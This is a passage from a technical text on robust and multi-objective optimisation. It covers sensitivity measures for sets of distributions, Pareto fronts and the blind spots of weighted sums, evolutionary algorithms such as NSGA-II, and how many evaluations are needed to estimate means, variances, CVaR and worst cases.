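Total variation, the simplest case, is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. With a budget of $\varepsilon$, the opponent moves $\varepsilon/2$ of probability from the lowest loss to the highest, so the expected loss rises by $\varepsilon/2$ times the range of the losses. Smooth divergences, such as relative entropy, grow with the square of a small change in the probabilities. A budget of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows changes of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the rise in expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses.

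A third kind of set caps each probability at $1+\varepsilon$ times its assumed value. The opponent raises most probabilities to the cap and takes the added probability from the outcome with the lowest loss, so the sensitivity is the mean minus the lowest loss. A fourth kind contains mixtures that give weight $1-\varepsilon$ to the assumed distribution and weight $\varepsilon$ to one of the distributions that define CVaR. Its sensitivity is CVaR minus the mean.

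For the table of four designs, these sensitivities are:

| Set of distributions | Sensitivity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth divergence | standard deviation (times a constant) | 5.24 | 4 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Total variation | half the range | 7 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Capped probabilities | mean minus lowest loss | 8.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixture with CVaR (worst fifth) | CVaR minus mean | 5.6 | 8 | 0.6 | 0 |

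A is more fragile than B by the first three measures and less fragile by the last, which depends on the high losses. D has no sensitivity, since its average is 9 whatever the probabilities. Like variance, sensitivity measures only spread, so a designer has to weigh it against the mean.

Gotoh and colleagues show the consequences with a shop that buys items for 2, sells them for 10 and pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Unsold items are worthless. They drew 100 demand values, each with a 90% chance of coming from a distribution with mean 10 and a 10% chance of coming from one with mean 100. The order with the lowest average cost was 24 units. The best order was 44 units with a set based on a smooth divergence called modified $\chi^2$ and $\varepsilon=1.7$, and 18 units with capped probabilities and $\varepsilon=0.45$.

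Both new orders are "robust", but one is larger than the ordinary order and the other is smaller. The shop's highest costs come from rare surges in demand, and a larger order reduces them. Capped probabilities penalise the distance between the average cost and the lowest cost. The lowest possible cost, reached when demand equals the order, is −8 per unit ordered, or −192 for an order of 24 and −144 for an order of 18. The smaller order therefore reduces sensitivity mainly by giving up the best results, and it leaves the shop more exposed to surges. Gotoh and colleagues recommend first looking at the cost distribution of the ordinary solution, then choosing a set whose sensitivity measures the side of that distribution that causes concern.

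Protection was also expensive in this example. With the $\chi^2$ set and $\varepsilon=0.114$, the expected cost rose from −13.2 to −10.3, a loss of 22% of the expected profit. Sensitivity fell from 211 to 190, about 10%, although the paper reports 7.7%. At an order of 44, the expected cost was −3.3 and the sensitivity was 186. The designer can plot expected cost against sensitivity to decide how much protection to use, as the next section discusses.

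If protection costs too much, changing the system may help more than changing the order quantity. Gotoh and colleagues add a contract that lets the shop return unsold items for 0.75 each, in exchange for an upfront fee equal to the expected refund. The contract pays out when sales are poor, so at an order of 44 it lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing the expected cost, though a real supplier would probably charge a higher fee.

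The Wasserstein distance, which robust satisficing also uses, does not help to choose an order here. Sensitivity under this distance is the steepest rate at which the cost can rise as demand changes. That rate is 10 for every order between the lowest and highest observed demand, because each unit that demand falls further below the order loses 10 in revenue. A small Wasserstein set therefore leaves the order at 24.

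Criteria that focus on bad outcomes can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities. For the CVaR of the worst fraction $\beta$, Gotoh and colleagues show that the sensitivity under total variation is the distance from the threshold to the largest loss, divided by $2\beta$. For B with $\beta=0.5$ this is 10, twice the sensitivity of B's ordinary average. A designer who averages only the worst 1% of outcomes is very cautious about bad results but relies heavily on the probabilities of a few rare events. One remedy is to minimise the highest CVaR over a set of distributions. Gotoh and colleagues tried this with total-variation, capped and modified $\chi^2$ sets on 1,082 months of returns for 30 industries. The total-variation set reduced total-variation sensitivity most efficiently, and the capped set was most efficient at reducing the sensitivity associated with capped probabilities.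 The modified $\chi^2$ set came between them on both.

### Where the small-set formulas fail

These formulas hold only for small sets. The total-variation formula assumes that the opponent can take all the probability it needs from the scenario with the lowest loss. Gotoh and colleagues prove it for $\varepsilon$ below the smallest scenario probability, which is only 0.01 for 100 equally likely observations. For larger sets the opponent may also have to take probability from scenarios with higher losses, and the expected loss then rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

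For the modified $\chi^2$ set, we can calculate exactly where the formula fails. The set contains the distributions with

$$\sum_i \tfrac12\,p_i\Big(\frac{q_i}{p_i}-1\Big)^2\le\varepsilon.$$

With $k=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, the highest expected loss is exactly $\mu+k\sigma$ as long as the weights $q_i$ from the section on doubt about probabilities are all non-negative. This requires

$$k\le\frac{\sigma}{\mu-\min_i L_i}.$$

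The limit is 2 for B and about 1.22 for C. At those values, their scores equal their largest losses, 11 and 5. For larger sets, the true worst-case expectations stay at 11 and 5, while $\mu+k\sigma$ keeps rising.

The limit also explains the odd results in the section on variance. When D's loss under the planned conditions fell from 9 to 0, its mean loss became 7.2 and its standard deviation 3.6, so the limit is $3.6/7.2=0.5$. Above exactly this value of $k$, the mean plus $k$ standard deviations rises despite the improvement. The true worst-case expectation never rises when a loss falls, because an average over real probabilities can't. It also never ranks D above C, however large the set.

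## One combined score or several objectives

A score such as the mean plus a multiple of the variance combines two objectives, and the choice of multiple fixes the trade-off between them before the search begins. A designer can instead keep the objectives separate, find the designs that offer the best trade-offs, and choose among them afterwards.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let $F_1(x),\dots,F_m(x)$ be the objectives, all to be minimised. Each one can be any criterion, such as the mean loss or the worst-case loss. Design $x$ dominates design $x'$ if

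$$F_i(x)\le F_i(x')\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad F_j(x)<F_j(x')\ \text{ for at least one } j.$$

A design is Pareto-optimal if no available design dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all such designs. Moving from one design on the front to another can lower one objective only by raising at least one other.

Let E now stand for a new design, with a loss of 8 at $d=2$ and 3 under the other four disturbances. The five designs compare as follows:

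| Design | Mean | Worst | Variance | On the mean and worst-case front | On the mean and variance front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 14 | 27.44 | no | no |
| B | 3 | 11 | 16 | yes | yes |
| C | 4.4 | 5 | 0.24 | yes | yes |
| D | 9 | 9 | 0 | no | yes |
| E | 4 | 8 | 4 | yes | yes |

B dominates A on both pairs of objectives. C dominates D on mean and worst case, but no design dominates D on mean and variance, because only D has a variance of 0. D therefore stays on the mean-variance front although its loss is higher than C's under every disturbance. Keeping variance as a separate objective doesn't remove this fault, which is its main one.

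This can't happen if the objectives are the mean and any monotone criterion. If one design's loss is never higher than another's and is sometimes lower, its mean is lower and its score on the monotone criterion is no higher, so it dominates the other design. Measures of spread such as the standard deviation, the semideviation and worst-case sensitivity aren't monotone, and all of them are 0 for D. A designer who worries about bad outcomes should therefore pair the mean with the worst case or CVaR. For a manufacturer whose components have to match, variation is itself a fault, so D may belong on the front, and the manufacturer can decide whether eliminating variation is worth an extra 4.6 of mean loss.

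### The blind spot of weighted sums

The most common way to find a Pareto-optimal design is to minimise a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_iF_i(x)$, a method that *ParetoChat* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Lotfi Zadeh. If all the weights are positive, the result is always Pareto-optimal, as *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes, because a design that dominated it would have a lower sum. If a weight is zero, the result is guaranteed only to be "weakly" efficient, meaning that no design beats it on all objectives at once, according to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). For example, if the mean has zero weight, C has the same sum as a design with a constant loss of 5.

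However, some Pareto-optimal designs don't minimise any weighted sum. If the worst case has weight $w$ and the mean has weight 1, the scores are $3+11w$ for B, $4+8w$ for E and $4.4+5w$ for C. E beats B only if $w$ is above 0.33, and it beats C only if $w$ is below 0.13, so no weight selects E. As $w$ rises, the choice changes from B to C at about 0.23.

A graph of mean against worst case shows why. The straight line from B to C passes through (3.7, 8), and E lies behind it at (4, 8). Minimising a weighted sum means moving a straight line towards lower values of both objectives until it touches the last available point. Whatever its slope, the line passes E before it reaches at least one of B and C, so E is never the last point. E lies in a dent in the front, and *ParetoChat* calls such points unsupported.

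Dents don't occur if the available designs form a convex set and every objective is a convex function of the design. Portfolio problems often meet these conditions, because the mean, CVaR and worst case are all convex when the loss is. Dents can occur when there is only a short list of candidates or the loss has jumps. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026) gives an example from structural design, where engineers want a part that is stiff but uses little material. The front in this example has dents where curves of locally best designs cross.

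Adjusting the weights can fail to produce a compromise even when the front is a straight line. In an example from *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, equal weights give every point on the front the same score, and any other weights select one of the two ends.

Whether a design lies in a dent also depends on the scale of the objectives. With mean and variance, E has the lowest penalised score when $\lambda$ is between about 0.083 and 0.106. With mean and standard deviation, no weight selects E, because it beats B only for $k$ above 0.5 and C only for $k$ below about 0.26. The Pareto front contains the same designs in both cases, because dominance depends only on the order of the designs on each objective, and variance and standard deviation rank them in the same order. A weighted sum also depends on the distances between the designs on each objective.

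One remedy is to use a different formula, the weighted Chebyshev score. It measures how far a design is from the best available value of each objective, multiplies each distance by a weight, and takes the largest result. The best available values here are a mean of 3 and a worst case of 5. With a weight of 3 on the mean and 1 on the worst case, B scores 6, C scores 4.2 and E scores 3, so E wins with the lowest score. A designer can reach every design on the front, including those in dents, by varying the weights.

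Randomising can also fill a dent. Suppose the designer tosses a fair coin to choose between B and C. The expected loss is then 3.7 overall and at most 8 under any one disturbance, so the coin toss has a lower mean than E and the same worst expected loss. *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that searches for such mixtures, and a variant that trades worst-case against average performance. In the paper's simulations of route planning for autonomous vehicles, the best single choices were overly conservative, and mixtures did significantly better.

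The gain matters only if the designer cares about the average over the coin toss. The owner of a single dam who tosses the coin still has an even chance of building B, whose worst loss is 11. A manufacturer who ships 50 units of B and 50 of C, all exposed to the same weather, loses at most 800 in total, the same maximum as for 100 units of E, and has an expected total loss of 370 instead of 400.

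### Setting limits on the other objectives

The $\varepsilon$-constraint method minimises one objective and puts a limit on each of the others:

$$\min_x F_1(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F_i(x)\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for } i=2,\dots,m.$$

If the designer minimises the mean and limits the worst case, the choices are:

| Limit on worst case | Chosen design | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | none | – |
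| 5 up to 8 | C | 4.4 |
| 8 up to 11 | E | 4 |
| 11 or more | B | 3 |

A limit of exactly 8 allows E, and dents don't matter because the method doesn't draw straight lines between designs. In *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, Jakob and Blume (2014) also expect limits to be easier to set than weights. Engineers know what a stress or a delay of a certain size means, whereas a weight is abstract. But the limits have to be achievable, and the first row of the table shows what happens when they aren't.

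The result can also be a tie, which a second search can settle in the same way as a tie on the worst case. Jakob and Blume cite a general test, by which a design is Pareto-optimal if and only if it minimises each objective when the limits on the others are set at the design's own values. Confirming that a design is Pareto-optimal can therefore take one search per objective.

Another drawback of a hard limit is that it rules out designs that exceed it only slightly. With the limit at 8, the method would choose E over a design with a mean of 3.1 and a worst case of 8.01. Solving the problem at several limits would reveal such a design.

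Limits and weights also treat safety differently. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, because a large enough improvement in one criterion can make up for any deterioration in another. With $w=0.1$, lowering the mean by 1 offsets an increase of almost 10 in the worst case. If a worst case above 8 means that the bridge falls down, no reduction in the mean should make up for it, and a limit on the worst case expresses this correctly.

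### Searching for the whole front

Weighted sums and limits each give one design per search. Evolutionary algorithms work with a population of designs, so they can spread it along the front and approximate the whole front in one run. The best-known method is NSGA-II, described in *A Fast and Elitist Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2000).

In each generation, NSGA-II creates new designs from the current ones, pools the two groups and sorts the pool into layers. The top layer contains the designs that nothing in the pool dominates, the next contains those that only the top layer dominates, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation from the top layer downwards. If the last layer doesn't fit, the algorithm keeps the designs in that layer with the most empty space around them, which stops the population from bunching in one part of the front.

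NSGA-II reduced the growth in sorting comparisons from $MN^3$ in earlier methods to $MN^2$, for $M$ objectives and $N$ designs. With two objectives and 100 designs, that is roughly 20,000 comparisons per generation instead of 2 million. It also keeps good designs from one generation to the next, and the user no longer has to set a parameter for how far apart the designs should be.

Jakob and Blume recommend such algorithms for new problems about which little is known, if someone is available to make the final choice. Tracing the same front with a single score would take about one run per point. The front these algorithms produce is still an approximation, and a gap in it may only mean that the search didn't reach that part.

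### Jin and Sendhoff's experiment

Jin and Sendhoff's *Trade-off between Performance and Robustness* (2003) was among the first papers to apply this approach to robust design. They objected that averaging over disturbances hides the trade-off between performance and robustness inside the averaging rule, so the optimiser returns one design and the designer never sees the alternatives.

They didn't think that either of the usual measures was sufficient alone, because expected loss ignores fluctuations that are symmetrical around the average and variance takes no account of how good the performance is. They therefore used nominal loss as one objective and a separate measure of robustness as the other:

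$$R(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_{x_i}}.$$

Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the loss among designs close to $x$, and $\sigma_{x_i}$ is the standard deviation of the $i$-th design variable among the same designs. A low value means the loss changes little when the design changes. Jin and Sendhoff estimated both quantities from designs the algorithm had already evaluated, so the second objective needed no extra evaluations. The next section covers how reliable such estimates are.

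With one design variable and small errors, $\sigma_f$ is about $\sigma_x|f'(x)|$, so $R(x)$ is approximately the absolute slope. Minimising it, like minimising variance, therefore favours flat regions even where the loss is high, and the high plateau of Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss is on the front for the same reason as D.

To find the front, Jin and Sendhoff used a weighted sum whose weights change during the search. In generation $t$, the algorithm minimises

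$$w(t)\,f(x)+\big(1-w(t)\big)R(x),\qquad w(t)=\Big|\sin\frac{2\pi t}{F}\Big|,$$

where $F$ sets the pace. With $F=200$, the weight on performance rises from 0 to 1 over 50 generations and falls back to 0 over the next 50. The population moves along the front as the weight changes, and an archive stores every design found so far that no other design dominates.

This approach can find designs inside a dent that a weighted sum would normally miss, because the population can't jump from one end of the dent to the other. It has to move through intermediate designs, and the archive can record good ones on the way. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* makes a related point, that a weighted sum can find designs inside a dent if the optimiser stops at local minima. In both cases the search may still miss some designs in a dent, and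 a short list such as A to E has no intermediate designs to pass through.

For the first test function, the front consists of seven separate points rather than a smooth curve along which a designer can fine-tune the balance. When only a few compromises exist, a small change in a weight either has no effect or replaces the design with a quite different one. Averaging would have returned a single design, without revealing the other reasonable compromises. The experiment used an artificial function built to have such a trade-off, so it demonstrates the method but not how often real problems look like this.

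Ray (2002), in *Constrained Robust Optimal Design using a Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm*, had used three objectives: the nominal loss of a design and the mean and standard deviation of the losses around it. Using three objectives records more about each design but rules out fewer designs. In the table, all five designs are on Ray's front. A is there because its nominal loss is 0, even though B has a much lower mean, a lower standard deviation and a nominal loss only 1 higher. The extra objective may also add little information. For $f(x)=x^2$, the mean and the nominal loss always differ by the same amount.

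### Problems that already have several objectives

Many design problems have several objectives even without disturbances. A bracket, for example, should be light and stiff, and manufacturing errors can affect both properties. Deb and Gupta (2005), in *Searching for robust Pareto-optimal solutions in multi-objective optimization*, proposed two definitions of a robust front for such problems.

Type I replaces each objective $f_j$ with its average $f_j^{\text{eff}}$ over a small neighbourhood of the design, and then looks for the Pareto front of the averages. Type II keeps the original objectives and adds a constraint,

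$$\frac{\lVert f^{\text{eff}}(x)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\le\eta,$$

so that only designs whose average is close to their nominal performance are eligible. Deb and Gupta consider Type II more practical, because the user controls how much robustness to demand through the limit $\eta$. In *Introducing robustness in multi-objective optimization* (2006), they tested both definitions on further problems with two and three objectives and on an engineering design.

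The difference appears even with one objective. Under Type I, B is best because it has the lowest average loss. Type II depends on the relative change from nominal to average loss, which is 0 for D, 0.1 for C, 0.33 for E, 2 for B and infinite for A, whose nominal loss is 0. With $\eta=0.25$, only C and D are eligible, and C is better because its nominal loss is lower. With $\eta=0.35$, E is also eligible and becomes the best choice.

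The Type II constraint has two weaknesses. It depends on where the loss scale starts, so adding 10 to every loss would reduce B's relative change from 2 to 0.18 and make B eligible at $\eta=0.25$. It also compares averages, so the effect of the slope cancels out. The design $x=3$ with $f(x)=x^2$ and errors of standard deviation 0.1 has a relative change of only 0.1%, although its loss has a standard deviation of nearly 7% of its nominal value. A constraint on the largest change in the neighbourhood would reflect this variation.

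*Many-Objective Robust Gait Optimization for a 25-DOF NAO Robot Using NSGA-III* (Gupta, Pratihar and Deb, 2025) compared the two definitions on the walk of a small humanoid robot. The four objectives were low power, high stability, steady joint torques and a short step time. Optimising one objective at a time gave extreme results. The lowest-power gait used 1.14 watts but took 4 seconds per step, and the fastest took 0.83 seconds but used 9.38 watts.

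Gupta and colleagues treated standing on one leg and on two legs as separate problems, and used NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II that spreads designs along evenly placed reference directions. They scored each front by its hypervolume, which is the share of the normalised objective space that the front dominates (higher is better):

| Phase of the walk | Definition | Mean hypervolume | Designs breaking a constraint |
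|---|---|---|---|
| One leg | Type I | 0.583 | 21% |
| One leg | Type II | 0.607 | 0% |
| Two legs | Type I | 0.707 | 13% |
| Two legs | Type II | 0.778 | 0% |

The Type I results exclude two constraints on arm movement that none of the algorithms could satisfy reliably, so the true gap in constraint violations is larger. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Type II is superior. The evidence on constraints is fairly strong, but the hypervolumes are harder to compare because the Type I values are based on average performance and the Type II values on nominal performance. Each figure comes from only two runs. Another algorithm, SPEA2, had an even higher hypervolume of 0.825 for the two-leg phase under Type II, but more than 90% of its designs broke a constraint.

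When several objectives are uncertain, the result also depends on whether the designer merges them before or after measuring risk. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) examines how to combine these two steps. Suppose a project will either cost 10 units more than planned or finish 10 days late, but never both, and the designer counts each day of delay as one unit of cost. Adding the objectives and then taking the worst case gives 10. Taking the worst case of each objective and then adding gives 20, which can't occur because the project never has both problems. If the exchange rate between days and cost is trustworthy, adding first is more accurate.

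### When separate objectives are worth the effort

Separate objectives are most useful when nobody knows the right weight, or when the people involved disagree about it. Suppose one member of a committee cares about the mean and another about the worst case. They can agree to discard A and D without discussing weights, and then argue only about B, E and C. If they had to agree on a weight first, they would be arguing about a number without being able to see its consequences.

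Some quantities, such as construction cost and the risk of injury, also have no accepted rate of exchange. Converting everything into money does not avoid this problem because, as Jakob and Blume point out, the result is still a weighted sum, with prices as the weights. They add that the conversion often redefines the original goals artificially.

A front with dents is another reason to keep the objectives separate, because optimising a single weighted sum may never find an option like E. A designer with a constant exchange rate between mean and worst case wouldn't want E, and so loses nothing by using a single score. But a designer whose reserves cover a loss of at most 8 doesn't have a constant exchange rate, and for that designer E is the best of the five options.

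The front also shows how much expected performance a designer gives up for robustness. Gotoh and colleagues remark that studies of distributionally robust optimisation rarely measure the robustness the method is supposed to provide, which makes it hard to answer the charge that the method is too cautious. They show that varying the size of the set of distributions traces out an almost Pareto-optimal front of expected cost against worst-case sensitivity. A designer can use this front to choose the size of the set. Others often choose it by a confidence level such as 95%, but Gotoh and colleagues object that such a level has no particular connection to how well the decision will perform.

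In their shop example, moving from the order with the lowest average cost to a moderately robust one lowers expected profit by about 0.14 for each unit of sensitivity removed. Moving from there to an order of 44 units lowers it by about 1.75 per unit of sensitivity, more than twelve times as much. A shopkeeper who saw these figures would probably stop near the moderate order, but one who had fixed a large set in advance would have ordered 44 units without knowing what the extra protection cost.

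### When one score is better

If the exchange rate is known and agreed, as when a factory knows the price of scrapping a part, a front only adds work.

A single score also suits automatic decisions, because nobody is there to choose a solution from a Pareto front. Jakob and Blume consider planning systems that repeatedly solve similar tasks, such as finding collision-free movements for an industrial robot. They used a "cascaded" weighted sum, which gives each objective a priority and a threshold as well as a weight. At first, only the top-priority objectives count towards the score. Once all of these meet their thresholds, the next group counts too, but it drops out again if a more important objective no longer meets its threshold. This lets the designer put avoiding collisions ahead of speed without deciding how much of one to trade for the other. Someone still has to set the thresholds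 and weights, but only once for thousands of similar tasks.

Finding a front can take too many evaluations to be practical. Gupta and colleagues used 200 designs in each of 200 generations, with 16 disturbed copies of each design, which makes 640,000 evaluations. If each took one minute, the search would last well over a year on one computer. Jordan (2025), in *Scenario Generation-Based Single- and Multi-Objective Robust Optimization*, faced this problem in planning missions for an unmanned ship, which has to arrive on time without wearing out its engine, in uncertain waves and wind. One of Jordan's methods uses a genetic algorithm to find the front. Another combines the objectives into a utility function, which allows the use of a faster single-objective solver. Jordan's other reason for combining them is that the trade-offs are difficult to analyse.

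That difficulty grows quickly with the number of objectives. Among 100 random designs whose scores on the different objectives are independent, on average about 5 are Pareto-optimal with two objectives, 14 with three, 28 with four and 44 with five. Dominance then does little to narrow the options for either the search algorithm or the person reading the results. If ten points are enough to cover a front with two objectives, similar coverage with five takes around 10,000. Jakob and Blume suggest considering a combined score when there are more than four objectives.

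A designer who can run only a few searches can still find several designs. Five searches, each with a different limit on the worst case, would usually show the general shape of a two-objective front.

### Someone still has to choose

The factory can build only one design, so whoever picks it from the front still has to weigh one objective against another. But they can now do so after seeing the available designs. Before the search, the designer has to decide in the abstract how many units of mean loss a unit of worst-case loss is worth. Afterwards, they decide whether to accept a mean loss of 4.4 instead of 3 to lower the worst loss from 11 to 5. Most people will find this easier, and choosing C shows that they value a unit of worst-case loss at no less than about 0.23 units of mean loss.

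Several methods can help the designer choose. If one objective has a natural limit, the designer can discard every design beyond it and take the best of the rest. The designer can also look for a "knee", a point after which further improvement in one objective requires a much larger sacrifice in another, like the moderate order in the shop example. In interactive methods, a person looks at a few designs and says which objective should improve and what they would give up for it, then the optimiser searches again. *ParetoChat* presents a way to do this by talking to a language model.

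Ranking formulas can choose a design from the front automatically. *A robust multiobjective solution approach for mean-variance optimisation* uses NSGA-II to find fronts for manufacturing processes, then ranks the designs on them with two such formulas. The rankings need some care because the formulas still weight the objectives implicitly. A common approach is to rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 along the front, then choose the design closest to the point where every objective is 0. For mean and worst case, the distances are 1 for B, 0.87 for E and 1 for C, so the formula selects E.

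Suppose someone adds a design J, with a loss of 14 at $d=2$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 2.8 and its worst case is 14, so it becomes one end of the front and widens the range of both scales. The distances become 0.68 for B, 0.82 for E, and 1 for both C and J, so the formula now selects B. Adding J has changed the decision even though J isn't selected, as can also happen with minimax regret. If the designer fixes the scales in advance, for instance from the largest acceptable mean and worst case, adding J can't reverse the order of B and E.

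## Estimating each criterion from limited evaluations

The tables so far list the loss of every design under every disturbance. An optimiser rarely has this information. It usually tests each design under some of the disturbances, calculates the mean, variance or maximum of the resulting losses, and ranks the designs by these estimates.

Suppose an engineer tests design B on five random draws of the disturbance. B has a loss of 11 when $d=2$ and 1 under each of the other four disturbances. The probability that none of the draws is $d=2$ is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. In that case, B appears to have a mean of 1, a worst case of 1 and a variance of 0, although the true values are 3, 11 and 16. It would then appear to match or beat A, C and D on all three criteria.

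### How many tests each criterion needs

If a design's loss has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ independent tests has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Design B has a standard deviation of 4, so its estimated mean is typically off by 1.8 after five tests and by 0.4 after a hundred.

The variance is harder to estimate. For normally distributed losses, the relative standard error of the sample variance is

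$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}},$$

which is 71% with five tests. Reducing it to 10% takes about 200, and more if the losses have a long tail.

CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, depends on even less of the data. In the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, a test contributes to the average excess only if its loss is above the threshold $c$. The standard error is therefore approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{standard deviation of }\max(0,L-c)}{\sqrt n}.$$

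For normal losses this is $2.47\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the worst 5% and $4.59\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the worst 1%. Matching the accuracy of the mean therefore takes about 6 times as many tests for the worst 5% and about 21 times as many for the worst 1%. The estimate also tends to be too low, because the formula uses the $c$ that minimises the average over the sample. With five random tests of B, the estimated CVaR of the worst fifth is the largest result, which averages 7.7 when the true value is 11.

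| Quantity (normal losses) | Error with 1,000 tests | Error with 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $0.03\sigma$ | $0.01\sigma$ |
| Variance | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | $0.08\sigma$ | $0.02\sigma$ |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $0.15\sigma$ | $0.05\sigma$ |
| A failure probability of 0.1% | 100% | 32% |

The worst case has no row in the table because a normal loss has no maximum. Where a maximum exists, the largest loss in a sample can equal it or fall short of it, but never exceed it. If a design fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the failure is

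$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a failure has probability $p=1\%$, a hundred independent tests miss it 37% of the time. Cutting that to 5% takes 299 tests, or about 3,000 if the failure has a probability of one in a thousand. In general, it takes about $3/p$ tests to reduce the chance of missing the failure to 5%. Even then, the tests only show whether a failure exists, and missing a single failure can make the estimate wrong by any amount.

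Random tests become less useful for finding the worst case as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Suppose the loss is the sum of ten independent errors, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The worst case is 10, but the largest of 1,000 random draws is usually below 6. A search that changes one error at a time and notes which direction raises the loss finds the worst case in about a dozen evaluations.

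### Explicit and implicit averaging

In explicit averaging, the optimiser tests each candidate several times and averages the results. The simplest version gives every candidate the same number of tests. Rakshit, Konar and Das (2016), in *Noisy Evolutionary Optimization Algorithms*, object that this wastes tests on candidates whose results hardly vary and leaves too few for the others. The earliest adaptive schemes that Jin and Branke describe increased the number of tests as the search went on, or gave more tests to candidates with more variable results. Other schemes test two candidates only until it is clear which is better.

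Implicit averaging tests each candidate $x$ once, under one random disturbance $\delta$, and averages across the population. *A robust solution searching scheme in genetic search* proposed this by analogy with biology. An organism's genes don't fully determine its body, so natural selection acts on $f(x+\delta)$ rather than $f(x)$. A genetic algorithm can do the same by adding a random error to each design before testing it.

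Tsutsui and Ghosh proved that this is equivalent to optimising expected performance if the population is infinite and selection is proportional, meaning that a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its reward. With infinitely many copies of a design, each with its own random error, the copies leave offspring in proportion to their average reward, which is the design's expected performance. The errors therefore affect selection only through this average.

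Both conditions matter. Many algorithms instead keep the best few candidates, which favours designs with variable results. If 50 copies of A and 50 of C are each tested once, on average ten copies of A are tested at $d=0$ and have a loss of 0, while every copy of C has a loss of 4 or 5. An algorithm that keeps the best ten would then keep only copies of A, although A's mean loss is 8.4 and C's is 4.4. Proportional selection with a reward of 20 minus the loss would give C about a third more offspring than A.

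With a finite population, the designer has to choose between testing more candidates and testing each one more often. A budget of 1,000 evaluations per generation could cover 1,000 candidates tested once or 100 tested ten times. Jin and Branke found contradictory advice on this choice. For noisy measurements, a study of one genetic algorithm favoured larger populations, whereas Hans-Georg Beyer's analysis of an evolution strategy on a simple bowl-shaped function favoured more tests per candidate. Larger parent populations were better on the same function when the algorithm averaged several parents to produce each new candidate. They were also better when the errors were in the design variables. The best split therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the problem, and results for a bowl-shaped function may not carry over to a loss with several valleys.

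### Choosing which disturbances to test

A designer who optimises on a simulator can choose the disturbances and so can get better estimates from the same number of tests. Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each uncertain quantity into $n$ slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different quantities at random. This prevents the draws from clustering at one end of a range by chance.

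For one uniformly distributed error and a loss linear in that error, the standard error falls from $\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $\sigma/n^{3/2}$. With ten tests, this makes the standard error ten times smaller. The gain is smaller when the loss depends on particular combinations of errors, because the method spreads out the values of each error separately but combines them at random.

The optimiser can also test every candidate under the same disturbances. Take $f(x)=x^2$ and compare the designs $x=3$ and $x=3.1$, with normal errors of standard deviation 0.1. Their average losses differ by 0.61. If each design gets its own random error, the difference between two single tests has a standard deviation of 0.86, and the worse design wins about 24% of the time. If both get the same error $\delta$, the difference is

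$$(3.1+\delta)^2-(3+\delta)^2=0.61+0.2\,\delta,$$

which has a standard deviation of only 0.02. One shared test settles the comparison, while separate tests would need about eleven of each design to be right 99% of the time.

Testing designs under the same disturbances makes comparisons less noisy when the designs do well and badly under the same conditions. If one recipe does well in a hot oven and the other in a cool one, testing both in the same oven makes the comparison noisier than testing them in independently chosen ovens. With a small shared set, the optimiser can also find designs that do well under those disturbances but badly under others. Jin and Branke describe a scheme that combines Latin hypercube sampling with one set of disturbances for all the candidates in a generation.

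### Reusing past evaluations

When the disturbance is an error in the design variables, evaluating one design provides information about its neighbours. A design aimed at $x=5$ with an error of 0.2 has exactly the same loss as a design at $x=5.2$. Evolutionary searches accumulate many such evaluations because they return repeatedly to promising regions. Jürgen Branke proposed using them to estimate a candidate's expected performance, which requires no additional evaluations. In an experiment that Jin and Branke report, this worked better than adding a random error to each candidate.

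A plain average of the neighbours would usually be too low, because the search concentrates where the loss is low. Paenke, Branke and Jin (2006) instead fitted simple local models to past evaluations and averaged the models over the disturbances. Evaluating such a model takes almost no time, so the designer can average it over as many disturbances as they like.

Kruisselbrink's two-pit loss shows what this can do and how it can fail. Errors are again up to 0.5 in either direction, and the search has already evaluated the centre of each pit and points on either side:

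| Local model | Narrow pit (7) | Wide pit (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola through three points, 0.5 apart | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Fourth-degree curve through five points, 0.25 apart | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Exact average | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The five-point curve is accurate enough to rank the pits correctly. The parabola ranks them in the wrong order because it can't match the sides of the narrow pit, which rise steeply and then level off. As with any surrogate, the remedy is to run more real evaluations, in this case near the designs the optimiser is about to choose.

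### Searching for the worst disturbance

The most direct way to estimate a worst case is a nested search, like the one Lim and colleagues used for tolerance, with an inner search for the most damaging disturbance to each design. This method needs many evaluations and tends to favour designs whose worst disturbances are hard to find.

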